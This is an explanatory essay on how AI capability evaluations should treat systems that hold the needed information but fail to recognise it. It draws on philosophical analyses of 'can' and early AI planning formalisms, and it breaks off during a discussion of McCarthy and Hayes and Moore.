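# Does an AI system "can" do a task if it has the needed information but does not recognise it? How capability evaluations should count such cases

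## What the question is

Developers, regulators and independent testers examine AI systems to find out what they can do. Their reports often conclude simply that a model can or cannot do a task, such as writing working malware. Neither conclusion is obviously right when the system has the information that would solve the task but does not recognise that it is what it needs. That information may be in what the system retained from training, in its instructions or in a file it is allowed to open.

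An invented example shows the difficulty. An AI agent, meaning a language model that works on a task by running commands and reading the results, has to open an encrypted archive. The passphrase is in one of 1,024 files that the agent may read, but nothing marks that file. When the evaluators give no help, the agent opens the archive in 4 of 100 runs. When they tell it that one of the files holds the passphrase, it succeeds in 30 of another 100 runs. When they tell it which file, it succeeds in 95 of a final 100 runs.

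Two evaluators disagree about whether the agent can open the archive. One says no, because an agent that fails 96 times in 100 is of little use to anyone who needs the archive open. The other says yes, pointing to the 95 and arguing that the agent lacks no relevant skill, since it reads files, picks a passphrase out of a text and runs the decryption program almost without fail. They agree about what happened in every run but use "can" in different senses. The second evaluator uses what philosophers call an effective sense, in which the agent can open the archive if some course of action open to it would do so, here opening one particular file and typing what is written there. The first uses a transparent sense, which also requires the agent to be able to tell which course of action that is.

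The 4 unaided successes do not settle the matter, because they do not prove that the agent recognised the information it needed. An agent that picked 41 files at random in each run and tried whatever they contained would open the archive about as often, since 41 is 4 per cent of 1,024.

Telling the agent that a passphrase is somewhere in the files adds 26 successes, which suggests that in many unaided runs it never considered looking there. Naming the file adds 65 more. The name narrows 1,024 possibilities to one, which is 10 bits of information, or the answers to ten yes-or-no questions that each halve the possibilities. The 5 remaining failures must have some other cause.

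### What a capability evaluation measures

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes a capability evaluation as a test of "what AI systems can and cannot do". The evaluator chooses tasks that represent the capability, fixes the conditions under which the system attempts them, and scores the results. The paper also distinguishes competence, which is having the capability, from performance, which is showing it on some occasion, so a failed run does not prove that the capability is missing. This distinction only partly settles the archive case, because the dispute is about whether picking out the right file is part of the competence being tested or one of the conditions that happened to obscure it.

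Other tests measure what a system tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 28 such tendencies, which it calls propensities, including risk aversion, conscientiousness and the habit of answering without the necessary knowledge. The two kinds of test also need different mathematical models. In a standard model of test results, the probability of success is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a is the sharpness of the transition from failure to success, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. More ability never lowers the probability of success. For propensities, *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) multiplies two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) and σ(a(u − θ)), and rescales the product so that it peaks at 1. Here θ is the strength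 of a tendency, and success is likely only when θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. In one of the paper's examples, a system must choose the fuller of two pots, a red one with $100 and a blue one with $101. Even a slight preference for red makes it fail, however well it compares numbers.

The agent in the archive example might fail for a similar reason. It may tend to give up after a few files, or to guess passphrases instead of reading. The score of 4 in 100 is the same whether the agent could not identify the file or was disinclined to search. An agent that identified the passphrase but declined to use it would be a different case, because it would have recognised the information.

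Evaluators usually try to bring out a model's best performance by adjusting prompts, providing tools, training it further or allowing more attempts. These methods are called elicitation, and their effect can be very large. Google DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark up to twentyfold, partly by giving the model tools and letting it reason in writing before it answered.

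Much of this help comes through the scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions and directs its attention. If a scaffold searched all 1,024 files for strings that look like passphrases and placed them at the top of the prompt, the unaided score would probably rise although the model had not changed. Whether the agent has become more capable depends on whether the scaffold counts as part of the agent. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) counts the scaffold among the background conditions of a test, like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases, but adds that a feature evaluators hold fixed across all evaluations may sensibly count as part of the model.

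A hint is anything that shows the system which of the information it already has is relevant. An unaided run is a test run without a hint, and a hinted run is a run of the same task with one. Giving the system a faster search tool or a second attempt is elicitation, but it isn't a hint because it doesn't show the system which information is relevant.

Even a proper hint can raise a score for reasons unrelated to its content. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, start from a widely circulated question about whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Most leading models answered "walk", although the car has to be there to be washed. They gave 14 models 100 scenarios of this type, each in four versions: the original, one without the hidden requirement, one that stated the requirement in a sentence, and one with a neutral sentence of similar length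 in the same position. If the neutral sentence helped as much as the hint, the hint's content would not explain the improvement. With the hint, Gemini 3 Pro scored only 2 percentage points higher than with the neutral sentence, while Llama-4 scored 29 points higher. An evaluator who compared only hinted and unaided runs could have mistaken the effect of extra text for the effect of stating the requirement.

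Seven of the 14 models scored more than 10 points lower on the version without the requirement than on the original, because they gave the cautious answer whether or not the situation called for it. Some of their correct answers on the original scenarios may therefore come more from defaulting to caution than from recognising the requirement.

### Where the information lies and how a system can miss it

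Information can be in a model's weights, its prompt or its environment. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model retained from its training text. The prompt is the text the model receives for the task. The environment is what the system can get at by acting, such as files, web pages and device settings. In each place, the information may be absent, present but out of reach, or reached but not recognised. The following cases are variants of the archive example.

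| Place | Absent | Present but out of reach | Reached but not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No training text contained the passphrase | The model retained it but cannot produce it under any ordinary question | The model states it when someone asks for it, but does not connect it with this archive |
| Prompt | The instructions do not contain it | The scaffold cut off the page that contained it before the model received the text | The model processes the sentence and treats it as an ordinary phrase |
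| Environment | No file contains it | The agent lacks permission to open the file | The agent opens the file, or could with one command, and passes on |

Strictly speaking, the question arises only when the information is available to the agent but the agent does not recognise it. The answer then depends on which sense of "can" is meant. If the passphrase is absent, or behind a permission the agent cannot get, nothing the agent could do would open the archive, apart from a lucky guess. The agent then cannot do the task in either sense, and the evaluators from the example would agree.

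In practice, AI agents sometimes find the information they need without recognising it. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers put a file containing the solution, named solution.sh, in an agent's working directory. A language model, acting as judge, then sorted the attempts in which the agent found the file and left it alone. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b worked on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it never acknowledged the file in 50 per cent of these attempts, and in a further 44.6 per cent it acknowledged the file but took no action. Another open-weight model, GLM-4.7, working on software-repair tasks from SWE-Bench, never acknowledged the file in 98.5 per cent of such attempts. The judge found no attempt in which either model left the file alone because it suspected a trap. An agent may see a file's relevance without mentioning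 it, and the judge may have misclassified some attempts. But since there was hardly any sign of deliberate rejection, the more natural explanation is that the agents failed to see the file's relevance.

The distinction between information that is out of reach and information that goes unrecognised is less clear than the table suggests. In *LiveAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of real-world tasks for agents, some agents planned the right steps but could not get the information because the website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio file. Others reached the correct government website but could not find the sub-page with the data, although nothing blocked access to it. They lacked the background knowledge to tell which link led there. Failing to pick out the right link in this way is hard to distinguish from failing to pick out a passphrase file from 1,023 others.

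Sometimes the agent does not look for the information at all. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) describes a request for captions on a video that was playing on an Apple TV. Most agents immediately turned on captions in the iPhone's settings without checking which device was playing the video. They could have found out through a documented action, but an agent does not look for a fact unless it has noticed that the fact is relevant.

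The boundary is even less clear when the information is in a model's weights, because a model has no list of its memories to look through. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) compares a fact that a model never stored to an empty shelf, and a stored fact that it cannot retrieve to a lost key. For instance, a model may know where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club. In a test with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the strongest models supplied 95 to 98 per cent of the facts when they saw the source text up to the missing item. The same models failed to recall 25 to 33 per cent when asked ordinary questions without room to reason first. A score that counts only right and wrong answers would treat those failures as missing knowledge.

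Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, then tested how little help a model needs to recover from such a failure. They supplied the first token of the correct answer (a token is a word or piece of a word, the unit in which a model writes) and let the model continue. On English questions whose answers had at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. The cue worked more often when the model had already ranked the right token highly. It corrected about two-thirds of the errors where that token had been the model's second to fifth choice and under a third where it had ranked below the top thousand, with no sharp drop in between.

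The models also continued a correct beginning more confidently than a wrong one of the same type and prior probability, although they rarely found the correct beginning by themselves. This looks like recognition without retrieval, but the first token reveals part of the answer, so a corrected error does not by itself show that the model had stored the fact. Sok and colleagues therefore call such errors "cue-recoverable". The same caution applies to any hinted run in which the hint contains part of the solution as well as a pointer to it.

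### Why the answer matters

Reporting that a model "cannot" do a task because it succeeded in only 4 of 100 attempts may understate what a person could get from it with one sentence of help. Harding and Sharadin note that inexperienced programmers may be able to create malware using a model that cannot create it alone. The archive agent's user doesn't need to know much either. Telling the agent only that the passphrase is somewhere in the files raises its success rate from 4 to 30 per cent, and someone who stole the files together with the archive might well suspect that the passphrase is there.

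Reporting that the agent "can" do the task, based on the 95, may mislead in the opposite direction. A company that runs the agent overnight on archives like this one will find about 4 in 100 open in the morning. A regulator who reads the same report could treat the agent as a threat that acts alone, when almost all of its success depends on someone who already knows the right file. If a developer has tied safety precautions to a capability threshold, the choice of wording could decide whether those precautions apply.

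The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, warns that its procedure may underestimate a model if evaluators misclassify failures that are easy to fix, and overestimate it if they wrongly dismiss failures as spurious. An overlooked passphrase could be classed as either a spurious failure or a real one. It looks trivial because one sentence in the prompt fixes it, but that sentence works for only one archive. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests are in general not sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, which is another reason to be careful about saying that a model "cannot" do a task.

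More elicitation does not remove the problem. According to Google DeepMind's paper, there is always some further way to improve a model's performance on a task, so there is no clear limit to how much an evaluator should do. In the archive example, the strongest hint is the passphrase itself, and an evaluator who types it into the prompt learns only that the agent can copy it. At some point before that, the hints begin to replace the ability instead of bringing it out, and two evaluators who agree on every number may still disagree about where that point is.

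## Opening a safe without knowing the combination

Philosophers have long had the same disagreement about people that the two evaluators have about the agent. Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, describes Maisy, who wants to open a safe but does not know the combination, 448-961-5237. Most people would say she cannot open it. But she can dial 448-961-5237, since her fingers work and nothing keeps her from the dial, and dialling that number would open the safe. Similarly, Cyril does not know the first ten digits of π, but he can say any sequence of ten digits, including the right one. In Schwarz's view, both have the skill and the opportunity and lack only information.

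### The effective and the transparent reading

The terms "effective" and "transparent" come from Schwarz, who defines both readings by what a person's intentions would bring about. On the effective reading, Maisy can open the safe because she could form an intention, to dial 448-961-5237, that would lead her to open it. On the transparent reading she cannot, because she would also have to know that this intention would lead her to open the safe, and she does not know which of the ten billion possible numbers to dial. Both readings count only intentions that the person could form. Someone with a severe fear of spiders may be unable to form the intention to pick one up, in which case she cannot pick it up on either reading.

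The full definition of the transparent reading includes a proviso for cases like Dotty's. She is alone in a room with one door, which she wrongly believes is locked. She can obviously open it, but she does not know that deciding to open it would cause her to do so. Schwarz therefore requires only that she know what her decision would achieve on the assumption that opening the door is in her power. Dotty meets this requirement, but Maisy does not meet the equivalent one for the safe, because learning that she has the power to open it would not give her the number. The proviso would not help Dotty either if there were three doors, only one of them unlocked, and trying a wrong door set off an alarm and locked the right one. She could then get out only by luck. An AI agent that gives up because it wrongly assumes that the system will block a command is like Dotty in the room with one door, and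 a prompt that says only that the task is possible should be enough to make it continue.

Schwarz later drops the requirement of knowledge and requires only that the decision give the person good reason to believe that she will succeed, again assuming that success is in her power. It is then enough that she thinks one possibility much more likely than any other. If Cyril thinks it 40 per cent likely that the first ten digits of π are 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3, and every other sequence much less likely, he can recite them. But the reason has to come from information the person already has. Schwarz imagines Maisy wearing a brain scanner that signals as soon as she forms the intention to dial the right number. She would then know that she was about to open the safe, but she still could not open it in the transparent sense, because her knowledge would come from the signal.

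Maisy does not have the combination in any form, so she is not quite a case of unrecognised information. A closer case is Schwarz's pianist, Charley, who can play the Moonlight Sonata but does not know that it is Eddie's favourite piece. He can play Eddie's favourite piece in the effective sense but not in the transparent sense, because if someone asked him to play it, he would not know what to play. Telling Maisy the combination gives her the solution, but telling Charley the title only gives him a hint, because he learned to play the piece long ago.

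It is also more informative to say that Charley "can" in the effective sense than to say it of Maisy, because nearly anyone can turn a dial but few people can play the Moonlight Sonata. Likewise, saying that a model could write a working attack program once someone has pointed out the flaw is more informative than saying that an agent could type the right passphrase, which is trivial.

Which reading people hear depends on the context. When they say that Usain Bolt can run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, they mean that he can do something that amounts to it, not that he can choose to finish in exactly that time. This is the effective reading. When the question is what someone ought to do, people use the transparent reading. It makes sense to advise Maisy to dial 448-961-5237, but it would be pointless to advise her to open the safe. Instructions to an AI agent are like advice in this respect,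 so someone who wants to delegate a task without supervising it needs an agent that can do it in the transparent sense. In other conversations the missing information hardly matters. Schwarz imagines somebody making a video who asks a friend whether he can recite the first ten digits of π for it, and the friend says yes and asks what they are.

### From possibility to trying

In the standard theory of words like "can", which Schwarz traces to David Lewis and Angelika Kratzer, "S can do X" means that S doing X is compatible with the relevant facts. For example, hydrangeas can grow in a place if the soil and climate allow it. A speaker holds certain facts fixed, and the sentence is true if S does X in at least one possible situation, or "world", where those facts are true.

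This works well for hydrangeas, but it implies that Maisy can open the safe, because she dials 448-961-5237 in one of the worlds. Excluding that world does not help, because the theory would then imply that she cannot dial 448-961-5237, which she can. Schwarz keeps the theory but restricts what counts as doing X. On the transparent reading, Maisy can open the safe only if she opens it transparently in some world, and she does not do so in any. He compares her to Tallulah, whose left arm is paralysed. Tallulah can lift that arm with her right hand, but people do not mean this kind of movement when they say that she cannot move her left arm.

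In *Agentive Modals*, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) think an account of ability should not start from possibility. They give the example of Susie, a small child who has never got a dart to stick in the board, who says she can hit the bullseye on her next throw. Nothing rules out her hitting it, but her claim is not clearly true.

On the conditional analysis, which G. E. Moore proposed in 1912, S can do X if S would do X if she tried. Maisy would almost certainly fail if she tried to open the safe, so on this analysis she cannot open it. But a person who would succeed may still seem to lack the ability. If 448-961-5237 happened to be the first number Maisy would try, she would open the safe if she tried, but only by luck. Other people have the ability but would fail if they tried. A good golfer may miss a putt that he was able to hole, and a healthy man can breathe normally for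 the next five minutes, although he would start to breathe oddly if he tried to. Mandelkern (2024), in *Ability vs. control*, adds the example of a lift in which the buttons for the second and third floors have crossed wires. A passenger who tries to go to the second floor presses 2 and ends up on the third, although she could have reached the second by pressing 3.

The act conditional analysis, which Mandelkern and colleagues propose instead, separates what a person tries to do from what she thereby achieves. S can do X if some action A is available to her such that, if she tried to do A, she would do X. In symbols, "S can do X" is true in the actual situation w if

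∃A ∈ D: S does X in f(w, S tries A)

D is the set of actions available to S, and f picks out the situation most similar to w in which S tries A. A may be X itself or a different action, such as pressing 3 to reach the second floor. If X is the only action in D, the analysis gives the same result as Moore's.

Whether a person can do X then depends on which actions are available to her. As a rule of thumb, Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available if she could reasonably settle on it as a way of doing X, or of not doing X. This normally requires her to know, given a certain description of her situation, that the action is a way of doing so. Pressing 3 is not available to the passenger as a way of reaching the second floor if the description contains only what she knows, but it is available if the description contains all the relevant facts, including the crossed wires. They call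 these the subjective and objective readings, which correspond roughly to Schwarz's transparent and effective readings.

Even the objective reading of "can" requires more than the possibility of success. Suppose Susie plays darts against Smith, an expert, and neither knows that the darts are slightly heavier than usual. Mandelkern and colleagues judge that Smith can hit the bullseye, because he only has to allow for the weight. Susie might hit it by chance, but nothing she could try would definitely work. An evaluator who uses "can" in the effective sense therefore still has something to test. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that picks every token at random. It might print working malware one day, but they hold that it has very few abilities.

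### A hundred buttons

Mandelkern applies the act conditional analysis to a case involving a bomb. Lucie faces 100 buttons. Button 77 will disarm the bomb and the other 99 will detonate it, but she has no idea which is which. There seems to be a sense in which she can disarm the bomb and another in which she cannot, or at least is very unlikely to be able to. On Mandelkern's account, the difference comes from how one lists her actions.

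The probability that Lucie can disarm the bomb depends on which list of actions is used, even though the buttons, the bomb and her knowledge stay the same. One list has an entry for each button, from "push 1" to "push 100", and one for pushing nothing. "Push 77" is certain to disarm the bomb if Lucie tries it, so the probability that she can disarm it is 1. The other list has only two entries, "disarm the bomb" and "do not disarm the bomb". If Lucie tries to disarm the bomb, she has to choose a button blindly, and the probability that she chooses the right one is 0.01.

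Listing the actions differently gives different results. Mandelkern shows this with the example of Jim, who has ten buttons in front of him and does not know that button 7 turns on an autopilot.

| How the list divides Jim's actions | Entry that could succeed | Probability that it does |
|---|---|---|
| One entry for each button | Press 7 | 1 |
| One entry for each pair of buttons | Press 7 or 8 | 0.5 |
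| Odd buttons and even buttons | Press an odd button | 0.2 |
| Turn on the autopilot or do not | Turn on the autopilot | 0.1 |

Mandelkern regards the intermediate values as a serious problem for the analysis, because in ordinary speech he can hear only the readings with 0.1 and 1. They are more useful to an evaluator, because they are the success rates Jim would reach with partial hints. If someone tells him that the button has an odd number, his chances rise from 0.1 to 0.2, and if they tell him it is 7 or 8, his chances rise to 0.5. The archive agent's 30 per cent success rate after a vague hint is one such value.

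The probability that matters depends on who is asking. Mandelkern and colleagues describe a similar panel in a plane that is losing height, where one of 100 buttons turns on the autopilot and the others ignite the fuel. If the crew ask whether anyone can turn on the autopilot, and a passenger called Lizzie answers "I can!" without knowing which button to press, they will rightly blame her. But a guard who has to prevent Lucie from disarming the bomb would be unwise to rely on the 0.01, since an accomplice can raise it to 1 by calling out the right number.

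Mandelkern and colleagues hold that the two readings differ in the information that goes into the description of the situation. Schwarz objects for three reasons. First, a transparent ability can depend on facts that nobody in the conversation knows. Dotty can open an unlocked door even if she and the speaker both believe it is locked. Second, "If the combination is 448-961-5237, then Maisy can open the safe" sounds just as false as the plain claim that she can open it, although the if-clause supplies the missing number. Third, he finds the same ambiguity in "ought". If a code of conduct requires Maisy to dial 448-961-5237, then in one sense she ought to open the safe, and in another the code does not require her to. This differs from the distinction between what she ought to do given all the facts and what she ought to do given her evidence.

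The point about the if-clause matters most for testing. Information in the evaluator's description of a task does not help a system that cannot use it. Dotty's case shows that a transparent ability also depends on the surroundings, so an agent that has recognised the right passphrase still cannot open the archive if the decryption program does not run.

### Does ability require control?

Philosophers disagree about whether Lucie would show that she was able to disarm the bomb if she pressed 77 by luck. Anthony Kenny argued in 1976 that luck is not enough. If Susie has a shuffled pack of cards face down in front of her, she can draw a card that is either red or black, since any card will do. But according to Kenny, she can't draw a red card or a black card in particular, because she has no control over the colour. Mandelkern quotes another philosopher, Willer, who similarly holds that an action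 is available only to someone who understands well enough how to achieve the outcome.

The rival principle is that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds is able to do it. It explains why "Susie cannot hit the bullseye, but she might" sounds contradictory.

Boylan's *Does Success Entail Ability?* rejects this principle but keeps much of its appeal. His counterexample is a poor darts player who always hits the board but, when he aims at the top or bottom half, often hits the other one. His next throw will hit one of the two halves. If success proved ability, then before the throw it would be true either that he can hit the top half or that he can hit the bottom half, but neither seems true. Boylan then divides the board into a million tiny regions. The player is certain to hit one of them, so the principle implies that there is a particular tiny region he can hit, which is not credible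 for such a poor player.

Boylan still accepts that people who did something were able to do it at the time, and that people who cannot do something will not do it. He reconciles this with the counterexample by holding that claims about ability can be neither true nor false while the outcome is open. Before the throw, it is indeterminate whether the player can hit the top half, but once the dart has landed there, it is true that he was able to. An evaluator who followed Boylan could say that the archive agent was able to open the archive in its four successful runs, but could not infer that it can open the archive in the next run.

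Mandelkern uses judgements about probability to defend the principle that success is enough. Suppose Susie throws wildly and hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws. Mandelkern says there is a one in a thousand chance that she will be able to hit it at three o'clock. If ability required control, the chance would be zero, because there is no chance that she will hit it in a controlled way.

Mandelkern uses another example to argue that people who give this answer are not just thinking of the chance that she will hit it. A basketball coach has to decide which of five players will take a free throw. One of them, Ginger, makes 10 per cent of her free throws. The chance that she can make this one seems to be 10 per cent, but the chance that she will make it is lower, because the coach may choose someone else. In the example of Kenny's cards, Mandelkern puts the chance that Susie can draw a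 red card at one half, and the same for black. Neither claim is likely enough to assert, which would explain why both sound wrong even if one of them is true.

Of these proposals, Mandelkern's is the closest to what a test measures. On this proposal, the chance that Ginger can make the shot equals the chance that she makes it if she tries, and a success rate over many runs estimates that chance. But equal rates can have different causes. A child who hits the bullseye once in a thousand throws and an agent that recognises the right file once in a thousand runs would get the same score, though only the agent would succeed by recognising something.

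Santorio, in *Ability as Dependence Modality*, ties ability to what the outcome depends on. In one example, Ben, a mediocre darts player, is about to throw a dart that a magician friend will steer to the target as soon as it leaves his hand. Ben cannot miss, yet it does not seem true that he is able to hit the target, because nothing about him makes a difference to the result. According to Santorio, "able" requires that facts about the subject, together with the laws of nature and some background facts, settle whether the thing happens. If they do not settle it, as with a beginner who may hit the target by luck, it is wrong to call her either able or unable.

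Santorio explicitly denies that the subject needs control, or even has to be an agent. People say, for instance, that an algorithm is able to approximate the solutions of certain equations. His condition is therefore easier to apply to AI systems than Kenny's, because evaluators don't first have to decide whether a model controls anything. It also identifies when help goes too far. If a scaffold replaced whatever passphrase an agent typed with the correct one, it would be playing the same role as the magician, and the open archive would not be evidence of the agent's ability.

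### What it is for a language model to try

Schwarz's definitions refer to intentions and knowledge, and the conditional analyses refer to trying. It is controversial whether a language model has intentions or knowledge, or tries to do anything. Harding and Sharadin propose a conditional analysis that does not depend on settling this. On their analysis, "a model can do X" means roughly that it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. More exactly, it means that under some set of background conditions, and across a range of test questions, the model reliably succeeds at X when the best explanation of its output is that it is directed at doing X.

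Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the mathematical function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. Their background conditions include the program that divides text into tokens, the method of choosing a token from the scores, and the prompt. They also distinguish a test question from the text the model receives. The question may be the pair of numbers 23 and 34, while the text may be "What is 23 + 34?" or a page of instructions ending with this sum. They call any procedure that turns questions into such texts a prompting strategy.

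They suggest a behavioural test for "trying", which in their sense requires no will. The output has to change when the evaluator changes something that matters for X, and stay the same when the change does not matter. A model that is trying to add 23 and 34 should change its answer when 24 replaces 23, but not when the word "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets this sum right, but it was not trying to add, because it would answer 57 to 24 + 34 as well. A model can also try and fail, for example by always giving an answer that is one too high.

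An evaluator following Harding and Sharadin's procedure puts many questions to the model under several sets of background conditions and discards every output that does not count as an attempt. If the model reliably succeeds in the remaining cases under at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. The distinction between attempts and successes also helps explain why different prompts work. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples get a model to try the intended task instead of another, while an instruction to reason step by step makes success more likely once the model is trying.

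Unrecognised information is a difficult case for this procedure. Suppose a language model has to state the combination of a safe, and the prompt contains twenty letters by the safe's owner. In one letter he writes that he uses his childhood telephone number for everything he locks. In another he mentions that the number was 448-961-5237. The model does not connect the two letters and answers that it cannot know the combination. The answer stays the same if the evaluator changes the telephone number, so the behavioural test counts the model as not trying, and the evaluator discards the run. The model makes the connection in all the remaining runs and gives the right number in nearly all of them. The procedure therefore counts the model as able to work out the combination, even if it does so in only a few runs out of a hundred. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries on only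 a narrow range of questions, but they set no limit on how narrow the range can be.

This use of "trying" differs greatly from the ordinary one. If Maisy turns the dial at random, hoping to open the safe, she is surely trying to open it. Yet she would dial the same numbers if the combination were different, so she would fail the behavioural test. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to apply their definition, and expect evaluators will sometimes have to examine a model's internal workings instead. If a blind guess or a fruitless search counts as an attempt, most of the model's attempts fail, and it lacks the ability. The two evaluators who disagreed about the archive could therefore both accept the analysis and still disagree, but about what it means to try.

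Harding and Sharadin also consider adding an intermediate action, as in the act conditional analysis. They need it for a model that training has made so averse to hate speech that it never tries to produce any. Such a model may still succeed if it tried, yet it seems to have lost the ability. They suggest measuring how available an action is to a language model by the probability that the model performs it in the given conditions. A model that made up ten random digits would have one chance in ten billion of writing 448-961-5237, so that action would hardly be available to it. After a good hint, the probability might be close to 1. This measure replaces the knowledge that Mandelkern and colleagues normally require with a probability that an evaluator can measure. However, a high probability is not the same as knowing the combination, since a model might favour a certain number for reasons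 unrelated to the safe.

### Does a hint help the model try, or change the task?

Harding and Sharadin's test does not count a success when the prompt contains the answer. If the evaluator adds the sentence "The combination is 448-961-5237" to the twenty letters and then changes the telephone number in the letter, the model will probably still answer 448-961-5237. In that case, it was not trying to work out the combination.

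They do not discuss hints that only point to information the model already has, but their test can be applied to them. Suppose the added sentence is "The letters contain everything you need to work out the combination". If the model's answer now changes accordingly whenever the evaluator changes the telephone number, but not when the evaluator changes what the owner says about the weather, the hint has helped the model to try. Its effect is similar to that of worked examples, and the model still has to find the two letters and connect them.

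The hint "The combination is the telephone number in the ninth letter" is harder to classify. With this hint, too, the answer will change with the telephone number but not with the weather. But we would expect this whether the model is working out the combination or copying a telephone number, so the behavioural test does not distinguish the two. Changing the letters so that the owner uses his wedding date instead would not help, because the hint would then be false, and a model that still gave the telephone number might simply have trusted it.

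It is more useful to consider how the hint was produced. Harding and Sharadin count any procedure that turns questions into prompts as a prompting strategy. To write "the ninth letter" for one set of letters and "the fourth letter" for the next, someone has to solve each puzzle first, so the prompting strategy does part of the task instead of the model. The sentence saying that the letters contain everything necessary is the same for every set, and anyone can write it without solving a puzzle.

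However, a hint can use the same words every time and still replace most of the model's search. "Look for a telephone number" does this if the combination is a telephone number in every puzzle of the test. To find out whether a fixed hint only prompts the model to try, an evaluator has to vary the kind of clue from one puzzle to the next. If the hint still helps, it is more likely to have started a search than to have replaced one.

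A specific hint can still be a legitimate part of a test. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do in general from what it can do in a particular setting. To test the second, the evaluator should vary only the conditions that could vary in that setting. Users of a commercial chatbot, for example, can change the prompt but usually little else. If the users already know which letter matters, a prompt that names the letter is part of the setting, and the model's task is to copy out a number. Someone who has stolen the letters and knows nothing about them can't benefit from the model's ability to copy out the number until somebody or something has picked out the right letter.

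## How AI researchers formalised "can"

AI researchers ran into the ambiguity of "can" when they tried to build machines that plan. A planning program compares the things it can do, so its programmers need an exact definition of "can". The definition has to allow the program several options, even though its code and inputs determine which one it will select. McCarthy and Hayes (1969) proposed such a definition in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*.

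### Cutting the agent off from the world

McCarthy and Hayes treat the world as a system of connected automata. An automaton is a device with a finite number of internal states. Its present state and the signals it receives determine its next state, and it sends out signals that depend on its state. A person could be one automaton and the room around him another. To find out what an automaton p can do, one cuts the lines that carry its signals to the rest of the system and feeds in signals from outside instead. Then

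can(p, π, s)

is true if, starting from situation s, some sequence of signals on the cut lines would eventually bring the system into a state where the condition π holds. The signals that p would actually have sent make no difference.

In a small example from McCarthy and Hayes, one automaton keeps a running total that starts at 0. At each step it adds the number it receives from automaton 1 and twice the number it receives from automaton 3. Automaton 1 sends a 2 at the first step and a 1 at every later step, while automaton 3 always sends 0. The total runs 0, 2, 3, 4 and upwards, so it is never 1. Yet automaton 1 can make it 1, because the total would be 1 if automaton 1 sent a 1 at the first step instead of a 2. Automaton 3 cannot, because the opening 2 is added whatever automaton 3 sends. McCarthy and Hayes think this notion of "can" is roughly right for a machine that decides by reasoning.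 Until the machine finishes reasoning, it has not computed what it will do, so it should consider everything that some sequence of its outputs would achieve.

When they apply the definition to a person, the answer depends on where they make the cut. If they cut at the joints, so that the signals are movements, they can ask whether someone fits through a hole. But the definition then also implies that he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If they cut where the nerve impulses reach the muscles, the limits of his muscles count, so he can no longer jump over buildings. He can still ride a unicycle, even if he has never learned to, because the right nerve impulses would keep him upright.

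To make their definition of "can" match ordinary speech more often, McCarthy and Hayes imagine an "organ of will" that makes decisions and sends them to the main part of the brain, which holds all knowledge of particular facts and tries to carry the decisions out. If they separate the person into these two parts, a man who does not know the President's secret telephone number cannot dial it, although he can if the question specifies the digits.

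The definition does not quite give both of these answers. Suppose the President's number is 202-555-0143. If the organ of will can send the decision "dial 202-555-0143", then one of its possible signals makes the President's telephone ring, so by the definition the man can ring the President. We can avoid this only by assuming that the organ sends only decisions like "dial the President's number", but then the man cannot dial those digits on purpose either. The answer therefore also depends on which signals may cross the cut, just as Lucie's chances with the bomb depended on whether the list of her actions had an entry for each button. If we cut the archive agent at the command line and allow every possible command, it can open the archive. If we cut at the prompt and allow only the instruction "open the archive", it succeeds in 4 runs out of 100.

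McCarthy and Hayes conclude that "one should not look for a single best notion of can", because each notion is useful in some circumstances. Even a notion based on the organ of will does not explain why someone says "I cannot go without saying goodbye, because this would hurt the child's feelings". If one kept narrowing the notion, people could eventually do only what they actually do, and the word "can" would be superfluous.

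For computer programs, they list three things that "the program can achieve the goal" might mean:

- There is a sub-program that would achieve the goal if it were in memory and running. The program need not know that it exists.
- There is such a sub-program, and the information in memory implies that it would achieve the goal, by a proof that the program is able to check.
- The program's standard problem-solving procedure will find the sub-program once the program takes on the goal.

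A program that has the needed information but does not recognise it may be able to check the proof but not find the sub-program. McCarthy and Hayes describe a program that does not look for proofs itself, which they call the Missouri program after the motto "Show me". An experimenter presents it with the steps of a proof, and it checks them and acts on the conclusion. Their paper covers only the information a machine needs, not the mechanism that finds solutions in it.

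### Knowing which action it is

McCarthy and Hayes also tried to express what a person must know to open a combination safe. Dialling the combination opens it, but someone who does not know the combination may be unable to dial it. They therefore added a term for the person's idea of the combination, which he can dial if he has one. He can open the safe if his idea equals the actual combination. The formula requires only that the two numbers be equal, so a lucky guess would count as knowledge.

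Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, objected that feasibility is too weak a requirement. If a safe's combination is 11L-22R-33L, dialling that sequence opens the safe and is feasible for anyone who knows how combination locks work. If feasibility were enough, all these people could open the safe, whether or not they know the combination.

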